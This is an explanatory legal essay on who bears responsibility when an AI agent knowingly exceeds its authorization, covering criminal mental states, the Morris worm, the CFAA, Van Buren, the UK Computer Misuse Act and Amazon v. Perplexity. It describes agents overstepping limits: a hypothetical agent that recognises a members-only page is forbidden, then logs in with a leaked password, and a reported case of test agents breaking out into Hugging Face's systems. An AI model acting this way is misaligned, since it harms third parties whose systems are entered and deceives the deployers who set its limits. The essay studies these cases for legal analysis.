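# When a software agent knowingly exceeds its authorization: legal and engineering categories and who is responsible

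## Scope, authorization and intent: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by opening web pages, running code, sending messages or spending money. The people who run agents limit what they may do, but agents sometimes exceed those limits, and sometimes their written reasoning shows that they had recognized the limit first. Lawyers and engineers have long distinguished machines that fail from people who act on purpose, and they attach different consequences to each. An agent that recognizes a limit and crosses it doesn't fit well into either category. It is therefore unclear whether responsibility for the damage should fall on the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it, the person who assigned the task, or nobody.

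In an invented example, a market-research firm sets an agent to compile a report on timber prices. The firm's standing instructions are to use public sources only. The best figures are on a trade association's website, behind a login page for paying members. In its reasoning, the agent writes that the page is off limits because the firm has no membership. A few steps later, it searches the web and finds a member's password posted on a forum. Without being asked to, it logs in and copies the tables, then finishes the report. Some days later, the association notices the odd login and hires a security consultant to find out what happened.

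### What an agent is, and what limits it

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that follows an objective and changes the state of its environment. The agent works in a loop, taking in information, acting, and then taking in whatever its action has changed. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a holiday in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). When a person asks for a holiday, the agent breaks the goal into steps (pick a place, find a hotel, stay within budget) and then makes the bookings.

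The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of an agent: a model that does the planning, instructions in ordinary language, a memory, and tools through which the agent reaches other systems. It also separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to act. This is the January text, which IMDA updated on 20 May according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the timber example, the firm gave the agent a very wide action-space, because an agent with a web browser can do most of what a person can do online, and then narrowed it with a one-sentence instruction.

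That sentence is an instructed limit. It exists only as words, in this case in a prompt, though it could also be in a policy or a contract, and it works only as far as the model follows it. The login page is a technical limit because access controls enforce it against anyone who lacks a password. The firm could have enforced its instruction technically too, by blocking the browser from submitting login forms.

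The agent's scope is whatever the firm allows it to do. Authorization is permission to use a computer or data, and it has to come from whoever has the right to control access, in this case the association. The firm could have widened the scope by deleting "public sources only", but it could not have authorized the login. IMDA gives a similar rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. (The wording of computer misuse statutes is a separate matter.) An act outside the agent's permissions is a scope violation, whether the limit is an instruction or a technical barrier. It is a knowing scope violation if the agent's reasoning or behaviour shows that it recognized the limit and went on. "Knowing" refers to that evidence and implies nothing about consciousness. The agent's written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought,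 is useful but incomplete evidence of why a model acted.

Authorization is often less clear, because nobody can write down every constraint in advance. With human agents, lawyers handle this problem through the concept of implied authority, which lets an agent do what it reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's illustration, a person who has to send a document overnight for at most $100 may choose the courier, but if he spends $150 he may have to cover the extra $50 himself. They also mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Whether the bot exceeded its implied authority is arguable, since eggs may have been expensive that week. The timber agent's case is clearer, because its own text described the page as out of bounds. But the threat of having to cover the excess, which restrains a human agent, can't restrain software,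 which has no money of its own.

Three human parties are involved with the agent. The developer trains and supplies the model. The deployer, which in the example is the research firm, runs the agent in a system. The user, say an analyst at the firm, gives it the task. One company can fill all three roles, and real supply chains are longer (IMDA adds platform providers and the makers of tools). Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that this differs from ordinary agency, where only a principal instructs the agent. An AI agent works under nested instructions, with the developer's rules applying in the background whatever the user asks.

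### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence

In criminal law, an offence's mental element is the state of mind it requires. The standard American list of four mental elements comes from the *Model Penal Code*. The Code is not itself law, as Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains, but many legislatures have adopted all or part of it. New Jersey, for example, enacted the same four elements in the provision that Justia's *General requirements of culpability* (2022) reproduces. The definitions concern persons, so we can apply them to a hypothetical human research assistant who does exactly what the agent did.

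A person acts purposely when the conduct or its result is his "conscious object". The assistant wanted the tables and chose to log in to get them, so he logged in purposely. He did not aim to harm the association, and would have been just as happy to get the tables from an open page.

Knowledge requires only that a person be aware of the relevant circumstances or practically certain that the result will follow. The assistant wrote that the page was off limits, so he knew he had no permission. He acted knowingly even though he had nothing against the association. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), reprinted by FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan describes a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and drives on, knowing the car will run him over. The driver would prefer a clear road, but he still acts knowingly. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* states that knowledge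 counts "whatever his affirmative desire", which applies to both men.

If the assistant instead writes that the password has probably leaked and that its owner might well object, then uses it without checking, he has consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He was reckless if that was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Recklessness here is close to knowledge, because under the code a person who is aware of a high probability that some fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist.

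For negligence, suppose the question never occurs to him. He takes the password in the forum post for a guest password and logs in, although a reasonable person would have seen the problem. The code requires a gross failure of care for negligence too.

One act can involve several of these mental states, because the code applies them separately to each part of an offence. The assistant logged in purposely, knew he lacked permission, and was perhaps only negligent about the consultant's bill. He generally does not have to know that what he did was a crime to be guilty of it.

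The Model Penal Code's descriptions still roughly fit the record when the actor is a software agent. The code itself does not apply, because it defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think this obstacle matters less than it seems. They argue that courts have never been able to observe anyone's mental state directly, that judges infer intent from conduct, and that they convict corporations, which have no minds. To test whether agents behave in ways from which courts infer intent, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a small web server with authentication while it repeatedly faced missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, and when a command failed, it almost always tried something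 else instead of just repeating the command. In a human defendant, such persistence supports an inference of purpose.

The result is suggestive, but the obstacles were faults, not prohibitions, so the trials provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when a rule blocks it. Gervais and Nay also disclose that a coding agent designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiment with little human steering. They want courts to treat some machine conduct as intentional for particular purposes and then attribute it to people, rather than put the agent on trial. This is one of several competing theories of attribution.

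### Crime, civil wrong and liability without fault

A crime is a wrong against the public. The state prosecutes it, and a court can fine or imprison anyone convicted. A civil wrong, or tort, is a wrong against someone in particular, who sues, usually for money. The same act can be both. For example, a prosecutor might charge the human assistant over the login while the association sues him for the consultant's fee.

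Most criminal and civil liability depends on fault, meaning a guilty state of mind or a lack of care. Civil cases require less fault. Ordinary civil negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm. The failure need not be gross, so a firm can lose a lawsuit over carelessness too minor to prosecute.

Under strict liability, the claimant must prove the harm and the fact that triggers liability, such as a defect in a product, but need not show that anyone meant harm or was careless. Some criminal offences work in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* describes "public welfare" offences that may require no mental element at all. How far strict liability applies to software varies by country. For England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Freshfields dates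 to 7 July 2026, gives a recent and fairly authoritative answer, though it does not bind courts and covers only non-deliberate harms. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that strict product liability typically applies only where the AI is part of a physical product. On that view, the timber association would have to prove that somebody was careless, because its claim concerns pure software.

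An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong when the employer is not at fault, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If a human assistant had used the password in the course of his work, the association might well have sued the firm on this basis. The taskforce thinks this would not work for a software agent. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a person. The taskforce does accept that parties with duties they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, are likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm, even if they were not negligent in using it. A firm probably owes no such duty to an unconnected trade association whose website its agent has entered.

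### Three questions

Any case of this type raises the same three questions:

1. Was the act a malfunction or purposive?
2. Whose state of mind counts in law?
3. Who pays, or faces punishment?

A system malfunctions when it departs from its specified behaviour, though safety engineers have finer categories of fault and failure. IMDA lists "unauthorised actions" among the harms that follow when agents malfunction, and gives the example of an agent that skips the human approval that company policy requires. The login fits this description because the firm had specified public sources. It can equally be described as purposive, since every tool worked and the agent met an obstacle, looked for a way round it and found one. Calling the login a malfunction directs attention to design and testing, while calling it purposive directs attention to the rules on intrusion, which tend to depend on what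 somebody knew.

Gervais and Nay use recklessness to address whose knowledge counts, because it moves the inquiry from the moment of harm back to the decision to deploy. If the developer had published tests in which the model used stray passwords, and the firm's managers had read them before giving the agent an open browser, the managers would have knowingly taken a risk. Managers who never looked would more naturally face a negligence claim, though a deliberate refusal to investigate can count as knowledge. Gervais and Nay expect ignorance to become harder to plead as evidence about agents accumulates. That seems right for behaviour that tests repeatedly find, but a criminal court might require more than a general awareness that agents misbehave. It might require something close to awareness of a substantial risk that this agent will use someone else's password on this job.

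The taskforce thinks careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm and developers of task-specific applications will often owe a duty of care. Developers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee. Contracts then shift the cost. The association might recover from the firm, and the firm from its supplier, even if no prosecutor charges anyone.

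### How the answer can be "no one"

Everyone in the timber case could have acted properly. The analyst asked for a lawful report, and the firm told the agent to keep to public sources. The developer may also have trained the model not to break into systems and tested it with reasonable care. If the offence requires knowledge of unauthorized access, that knowledge appears only in the agent's reasoning text, and the agent is not a legal person. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes a passage in which the Law Commission foresees cases where "no natural or legal person is liable".

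Philosophers and lawyers call this the responsibility gap. Krook traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but that a learning machine may act in ways its maker can neither foresee nor control. On Matthias's account, society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does. Krook applies this argument to agents and adds the user, who gave the prompt but could not predict what would follow. He also discusses the problem of "many hands", where several parties' instructions and several agents combine, making it hard to identify one person whose decision produced the harm.

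The size of the gap depends a good deal on the legal rule. Gervais and Nay note that unpredictability has never been a complete defence for someone who delegates, since human agents surprise their principals too. Negligence doesn't require anyone to have intended the login, which is largely why the taskforce finds English civil law adequate. The gap is widest for crimes that require purpose or knowledge. In civil law it opens when everyone took reasonable care and no strict liability rule applies. Whoever suffered the loss then bears it, so the association pays its own consultant.

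Courts and prosecutors may also hold the wrong person responsible. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that when the machine has no culpable mind, liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. In the timber case, that would be the analyst.

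## The Morris worm and the law of unauthorized access

The nearest thing American courts have to a precedent for the timber agent is a case about a program that a student released in 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science doctoral student at Cornell, wrote a program that copied itself across the Internet. He tried to limit its spread but lost control of it. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The appeal depended on how much of what a program did its owner must have intended to be convicted, when the program did more than the owner wanted. Congress has since rewritten parts of the CFAA, but agents raise the same question.

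### How the worm got out of hand

Morris wanted to show how weak the security of computer networks was. His program was a worm, which travelled from machine to machine without attaching itself to other software. It could get into a computer in four ways. It exploited a bug in SEND MAIL, which passed email between computers, and another in "finger demon", which let people look up limited information about another computer's users. It also used "trusted hosts", a feature that let some users move between machines without a password, and it guessed passwords by trying combinations of letters in quick succession.

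Morris did not want the worm to break anything. A computer running many copies would slow down and eventually crash, which would also reveal the worm. He therefore had the worm check whether a computer already held a copy and stay off if it did. He realized that other programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

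A rough calculation suggests why the rule failed. Once the worm is on most machines, nearly every check finds an existing copy, so each copy makes a new one about once in seven checks. Morris was relying on shutdowns to clear the copies, and a typical computer shut down every week or two. With weekly shutdowns, the number of copies holds steady only if each copy makes about one check a day. If they check more often, the copies multiply, and each new copy makes checks too. Morris badly underestimated how often copies would check each computer.

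Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines around the country crashed or stopped responding. When he saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he asked a friend at Harvard for help. They sent an anonymous message telling programmers how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm reached leading universities, military sites and medical research facilities. The estimated cost of dealing with it at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000. The trial court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

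### What Morris had to intend

The provision in force at the time made it a crime to intentionally access a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damage information or keep legitimate users out, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris had meant to get into the computers, but he argued that the government also had to prove he meant to keep people from using them, because "intentionally" applied to both the access and the harm.

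The Second Circuit held that the government had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the harm. The trial judge had thought the text clear enough without further research, and the government defended that view by pointing to a comma that separates the access from the damage. The Second Circuit found the comma inconclusive and turned to the history of the Act. Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in the 1984 version, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" before the access only. A Senate report explained the change from "knowingly" to "intentionally" as protection for people who stumble into someone else's files, a concern that has little to do with damage. Some evidence supported Morris, including a House report that called the new offence "malicious damage", but the judges didn't find it strong enough.

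This made his attempt to slow the copying legally irrelevant. The attempt was good evidence that he had not wanted to crash anything, but the prosecution did not need to prove that he wanted to.

Morris also argued that he had permission. He could lawfully use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and from those he could send mail to other machines and look up their users. At most, he said, he had exceeded his authorization, which this provision did not punish. The court rejected this argument because he had not used the mail and lookup programs "in any way related to their intended function". He had found holes in them that let him into other computers. The worm was also designed to spread to machines where he had no account, and to guess their passwords.

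The intended-function test applies fairly easily to agents because it depends on how a feature is used, regardless of who or what uses it. A login form is meant to admit members, so an agent that enters a stranger's leaked password is not using the form for its intended function. Morris's password guessing is a close parallel.

The judges thought the jury needed no definition of "authorization" because the word is in common use and has no ambiguous meaning. That view seems less convincing now, since the Supreme Court split six to three over a closely related phrase thirty years later.

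### The Act today

The current text is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, headed *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Its offences apply to "whoever" commits the listed acts. The section defines a person as an individual, a firm, a corporation, a government body or some other "legal or other entity", so a company can be a defendant. The last phrase is broad, but reading it to include a program would be a stretch, because the law has no way to sue or punish a program.

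The broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any that affect interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice covers almost every computer connected to the internet. The offence doesn't require proof of damage. A human assistant who copied the timber tables with a stranger's password would probably have committed it.

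Section 1030(a)(5) creates three further offences of causing damage, which the Act defines as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

| Offence | What the person must do | Mental element for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Intentional damage | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intent to cause damage without authorization |
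| (B) Reckless damage | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorization | Recklessness |
| (C) Damage and loss | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorization | None |

The damage-and-loss offence preserves the rule from Morris's case, and he would be guilty of it today. Morris knew that accumulating copies would crash a machine and still chose to let one in seven through, so a prosecutor could probably also prove reckless damage, though intentional damage would be much harder to prove.

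In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's client alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) consider the reckless-damage offence the most likely basis for charging a company over its agent. A prosecutor could argue that a company disregards a known risk when it sets a capable model to exploiting software flaws with the model's safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. That may well be true, but recklessness is the mental element only for the damage. The prosecutor must first show that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and a company that carelessly lets an agent loose has not obviously done so. None of the offences in the table covers a person who is merely reckless about whether a break-in will happen.

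Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent against a carmaker whose remote software update caused unintended damage. The case has the same limitation as a guide, because the carmaker accessed the vehicle on purpose, even though it did not expect the harm.

Another law firm's advisory, Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), suggests that wilful blindness might substitute for the required mental state. Under this doctrine, a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can be treated as knowing it, which might apply to a company that never checks how its agents get their results. The doctrine fits offences that require knowledge, but it is less clear whether it can satisfy a requirement of intention, because Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 out of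 concern that the older word would cover too many people.

Alston & Bird separates three situations. If the user tells the agent to hack, the user is liable, as with any other tool. If the agent does something that neither developer nor operator could have anticipated, intent will be very hard to prove. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, the firm expects courts to consider how foreseeable the break-in was. This last test seems generous to prosecutors, because the statute says "intentionally" and people can foresee a result without intending it. Still, a company that had ignored warnings or seen the same agent break in before would be in a much worse position, because at some point it would be expecting a break-in rather than just risking one.

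No criminal court has yet tested these arguments. Alston & Bird knew of no criminal CFAA case over autonomous hacking by AI agents as of late July 2026, and Cohen and colleagues, writing a few days later, found no ruling on how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not change the offences.

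The CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation or an injunction. The plaintiff must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but physical injury, interference with medical care, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to certain federal computers can suffice instead. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, so the timber association could count its consultant's bill toward the $5,000.

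Cohen and colleagues think this could let victims recover on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. But the claimant still has to prove a violation of the Act, including its mental element, though to a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. The Act also bars suits under this provision for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which rules out the most natural complaint against a developer. Civil courts have nonetheless begun to apply the Act to agents, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts.

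### Van Buren and limits that exist only in words

In the discussion so far, the agent got past a password. Many scope violations break an instruction without getting past any barrier, and the leading authority on those is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a law enforcement database for money. His password was valid and he had access to the database, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The government said he had exceeded his authorized access, which the CFAA defines as using authorized access to obtain or alter information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". It argued that the word "so" covered the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. The Supreme Court held that "so" referred only to the method of obtaining the information, namely using a computer that one has permission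 to access. If Van Buren could properly pull up that record on that computer for some purpose, he did not violate the CFAA by pulling it up for a corrupt one.

The Court called this a gates-up-or-down inquiry. A person either can or cannot access a computer, and either can or cannot access a particular area within it. The Court also reasoned that if breaking a computer-use policy were a federal crime, an employee who broke one by reading the news on a work computer would be a criminal. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, compared Van Buren to a valet, who may take the keys to park a car but not to go for a joyride.

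In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technological barriers count as gates, or whether limits in contracts and policies can count too. EFF, a digital-rights group, cites law professor Orin Kerr's suggestion that the Court may have left the question open to keep a six-vote majority. EFF also notes that the Court refused to let the outcome depend on whether a rule was worded as a limit on access or on use. It thinks this makes it unlikely that clever drafting can turn a website's terms of service into a gate. The next footnote, highlighted in a Lawfare analysis, links the inquiry to authentication, the process by which a computer checks a user's credentials. This also favors technical limits, but neither footnote settles the question.

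When an agent breaks only an instructed limit, the result depends on who set the limit and what kind of limit it is. Suppose the timber firm's agent ignores "public sources only" in a milder way, by copying figures from a members' page that the association forgot to lock. The agent has disobeyed the firm, but the CFAA probably doesn't apply, because the firm doesn't control access to the association's computer and the page has no gate.

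Suppose the agent has a valid account on the firm's own systems, and the firm tells it to use the customer database only for billing. If the agent uses the database for marketing, it does not exceed authorized access under *Van Buren*, because the instruction restricts only the purpose of access. If the firm instead tells the agent never to open the payroll folder but leaves the folder unlocked, the instruction restricts what the agent may access. The Supreme Court left open in a footnote whether breaking that kind of limit is enough for liability. The outcome is uncertain, though after *Van Buren* most of the reasoning favours the defendant.

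The offences of reckless damage and of damage and loss cover only access "without authorization", not access that exceeds authorization. An agent with valid credentials that wipes a database after being told not to therefore falls outside both. The intentional-damage offence doesn't depend on access, but it applies only if a person meant to cause the damage.

In all of these examples, it makes no difference whether the agent recognized the limit. Even if the agent wrote in its reasoning that the payroll folder was forbidden, the folder would still be open to it. A knowing scope violation is therefore often not unauthorized access under the CFAA.

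The original timber agent did meet a gate, since it logged in with someone else's password. One can object that the password worked, so the agent did not get round the gate. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the Court never explained how a wrongdoer must get round a gate. But the Second Circuit counted guessed passwords as evidence of unauthorized access, and a found password is hard to distinguish from a guessed one. The same reasoning applies to an agent that enters through an undiscovered software flaw, roughly as the worm did with SEND MAIL.

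### The British Act

Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows that at the time. The person need not succeed in gaining access or cause any damage. The intent also need not be directed at any particular computer, program or data. This would have suited the prosecution of Morris, who could not have listed the machines his worm would reach.

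Section 17 defines access as unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from someone who is. The definition does not require a technical barrier, and an owner can refuse consent in words. A limit that a computer's owner sets by instruction therefore seems to have more legal force in Britain than in the United States after *Van Buren*. If a company's agent exceeds the company's instructions about the company's own computers, however, the company is unlikely to have committed unauthorized access, because it controls access to those computers.

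Agents raise a problem of timing, because the person must know that the access is unauthorized when he causes the computer to perform the function. If the analyst starts the timber agent at nine and it finds the password at ten, nobody at nine intended an unauthorized login or knew of one. The answer might differ if the analyst read the agent's reasoning at half past nine, saw what it was about to do and let it run. Even then, a court would have to decide whether leaving a program running counts as causing the computer to perform the function.

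Section 3, on impairing computers, defines "doing an act" to include "causing an act to be done", which fits people who work through software rather well. It covers recklessness, but only about the impairment. The person must still know that the act itself is unauthorized. Section 3ZA, which covers serious damage to things like human welfare or national security and carries up to life imprisonment in the gravest cases, has the same structure. The British offences therefore have about the same limit as the American one for reckless damage.

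Section 3A also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit one of the other offences. A developer whose own tests show its model breaking into systems might worry about this. But the section seems not to apply to a break-in that the agent carries out on its own, because if no human had the knowledge that section 1 requires, nobody committed the section 1 offence.

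In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies this as a possible gap in the legislation and asks whether Parliament should create a new offence for anyone who, through recklessness or negligence, releases a system that could do real damage to other people's computers. Such an offence would attach fault to the decision to release the system, where there is a human state of mind to assess. It would also expand criminal law considerably, and its effect would depend heavily on how Parliament defined the systems it covered.

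Reform of the Act is under way, but it has mostly concerned security researchers and police powers. In December 2025 the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who look for security flaws. According to the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for such a defence, a committee on a separate cybersecurity bill debated changes to the Act in February 2026, and their sponsors withdrew them after ministers gave assurances. The government then announced its own reform in the King's Speech in May. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that this reform would help security professionals and give the police updated powers, including a new Cyber Crime Risk Order.

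The planned defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, according to people briefed on the proposals and cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. Only accredited researchers, about 300 people at the time, would qualify, and they would have to carry out the tests personally. Nobody had addressed whether a researcher who has an AI agent do the scanning would meet that requirement.

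As of early December 2026, none of this is law. On 26 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the government expects to introduce the National Security Bill, which will contain the reform, next year. A Cabinet Office announcement of 3 December about ransomware, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), also describes the bill as forthcoming. Two items in the recent budget are perhaps more relevant to agents. According to Martin, the government committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit for threats from autonomous agents, and it will consult next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". None of the reported proposals would create the release offence that Mishcon de Reya describes.

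### How far Morris's case reaches

The worm has a lot in common with a modern agent. After its release, it acted without further direction on machines its author had never heard of. Morris had given it a limit, but the limit failed and the damage went far beyond what he wanted. The Second Circuit still readily treated the worm's actions as Morris's own. Its opinion does not suggest that a program's independence might reduce its author's responsibility, so it offers little support to a company arguing that its agent acted on its own.

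However, Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. He chose each of the four ways in and wrote the code for them, so when the worm guessed a password, it was carrying out his plan. He did not intend it to make as many copies as it did. In the timber agent's case, the damage is trivial, but nobody at the firm intended the login. That matters because, under the ruling in Morris's case, the prosecution has to prove intent to gain unauthorized access.

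Security testing falls between the two. The testers want the agent to break into computers, but only those set up for the test. If it leaves the test environment and enters a stranger's system, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, a prosecutor could point out that Morris did not pick his targets one by one either. The defence would reply that Morris knew his targets belonged to other people, while the testers thought theirs did not. The defence probably has the better argument under the text of the CFAA, since Congress wanted to spare people who access someone else's files by mistake. That argument may be weaker a second time. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organization in this position to find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen what happened.

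## Amazon v. Perplexity: who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts

Nobody disputed that Morris accessed the computers his worm entered, because he wrote the program and released it himself. With a commercial agent, a company supplies the software and a customer directs it, so either could be the one accessing the computer. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI startup, over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in August 2026 that the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, no federal appeals court had applied the CFAA to AI agents before.

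### How the Assistant works

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a shopper who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find her a kettle. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), described a process that goes roughly like this:

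1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on the shopper's computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, if necessary with the shopper's instructions and any relevant browsing history.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

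The cycle repeats until the Assistant has found the kettle. Only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers determine where to click, but the clicks happen on the shopper's computer. Each company built its case on one of these two facts.

Amazon therefore sees requests from a customer's computer, made through that customer's account. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

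### The site's permission and the user's permission

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. It repeated this afterwards, but Perplexity carried on. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents because they don't look at advertising, as Brittain reported in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*. Amazon has its own agents, which it launched in 2025.

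Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a defendant while the case is pending. To get it, Amazon had to show, among other things, that it would probably win. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California thought the question was close but granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the users' permission made no difference to her. Amazon's losses easily exceeded the $5,000 minimum because its employees had spent many hours detecting and blocking Comet.

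This reasoning follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting friends and, with their consent, had invitations sent within Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Power might at first have reasonably taken its users' consent as permission to enter Facebook's computers, but not after it received the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

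A good argument for the rule is that a customer controls her account, but Amazon controls the computers that store it, and authorization has to come from whoever controls access. But the rule applies to third parties, so a court must first decide whether an agent is one. A customer who clicks through the pages herself needs no separate permission for her browser, while Amazon can object if she hires a stranger to log in for her.

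Judge Chesney's short order did not discuss which of these an AI agent resembles. Kieran McCarthy criticized this omission in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. McCarthy saw Comet as the user's delegated representative and wanted the court to consider whether the law should treat it like a browser or a human assistant.

The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it for the duration of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

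### "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

Perplexity's main argument on appeal was that accessing a computer means entering it, which is how the Supreme Court read the word in *Van Buren*. Perplexity argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's, because Amazon's data went first to the user's computer and Perplexity only received screenshots from there. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's servers.

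Perplexity also relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had sent to its users. A district court had declined to treat that as access to Facebook's computers. Amazon replied that the extension collected data passively while people browsed, whereas the Assistant navigates the site. According to Amazon, Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions, and Perplexity admitted that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that Perplexity should therefore be responsible for the Assistant's actions, as Power had been for the invitations.

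Three judges heard the case in Seattle on 11 June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could picture the user handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker thought the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

The question matters because the CFAA covers only intentional access. Perplexity argued that the Assistant "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do", so any intent belonged to the user. Amazon wanted the court to attribute the Assistant's autonomous actions to Perplexity. Neither argument depended on the Assistant having an intention of its own. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of Perplexity that day, though they struggled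 with both sides' arguments. They later decided the appeal on access and did not answer Hinderaker's question.

### The August ruling

On 4 August the panel lifted the injunction and sent the case back to Judge Chesney. It considered three ways Perplexity might have accessed Amazon's computers.

Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers directly, since its own servers never communicated with them. The Assistant could not be the one accessing them either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the panel took that word to cover only persons. Smith wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", no matter how capable it has become. The panel cited a dictionary for the meaning of "whoever", along with a definition from the federal firearms chapter that includes companies as well as individuals. It did not discuss the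 CFAA's own, broader definition of a person, though doing so would probably not have changed the result.

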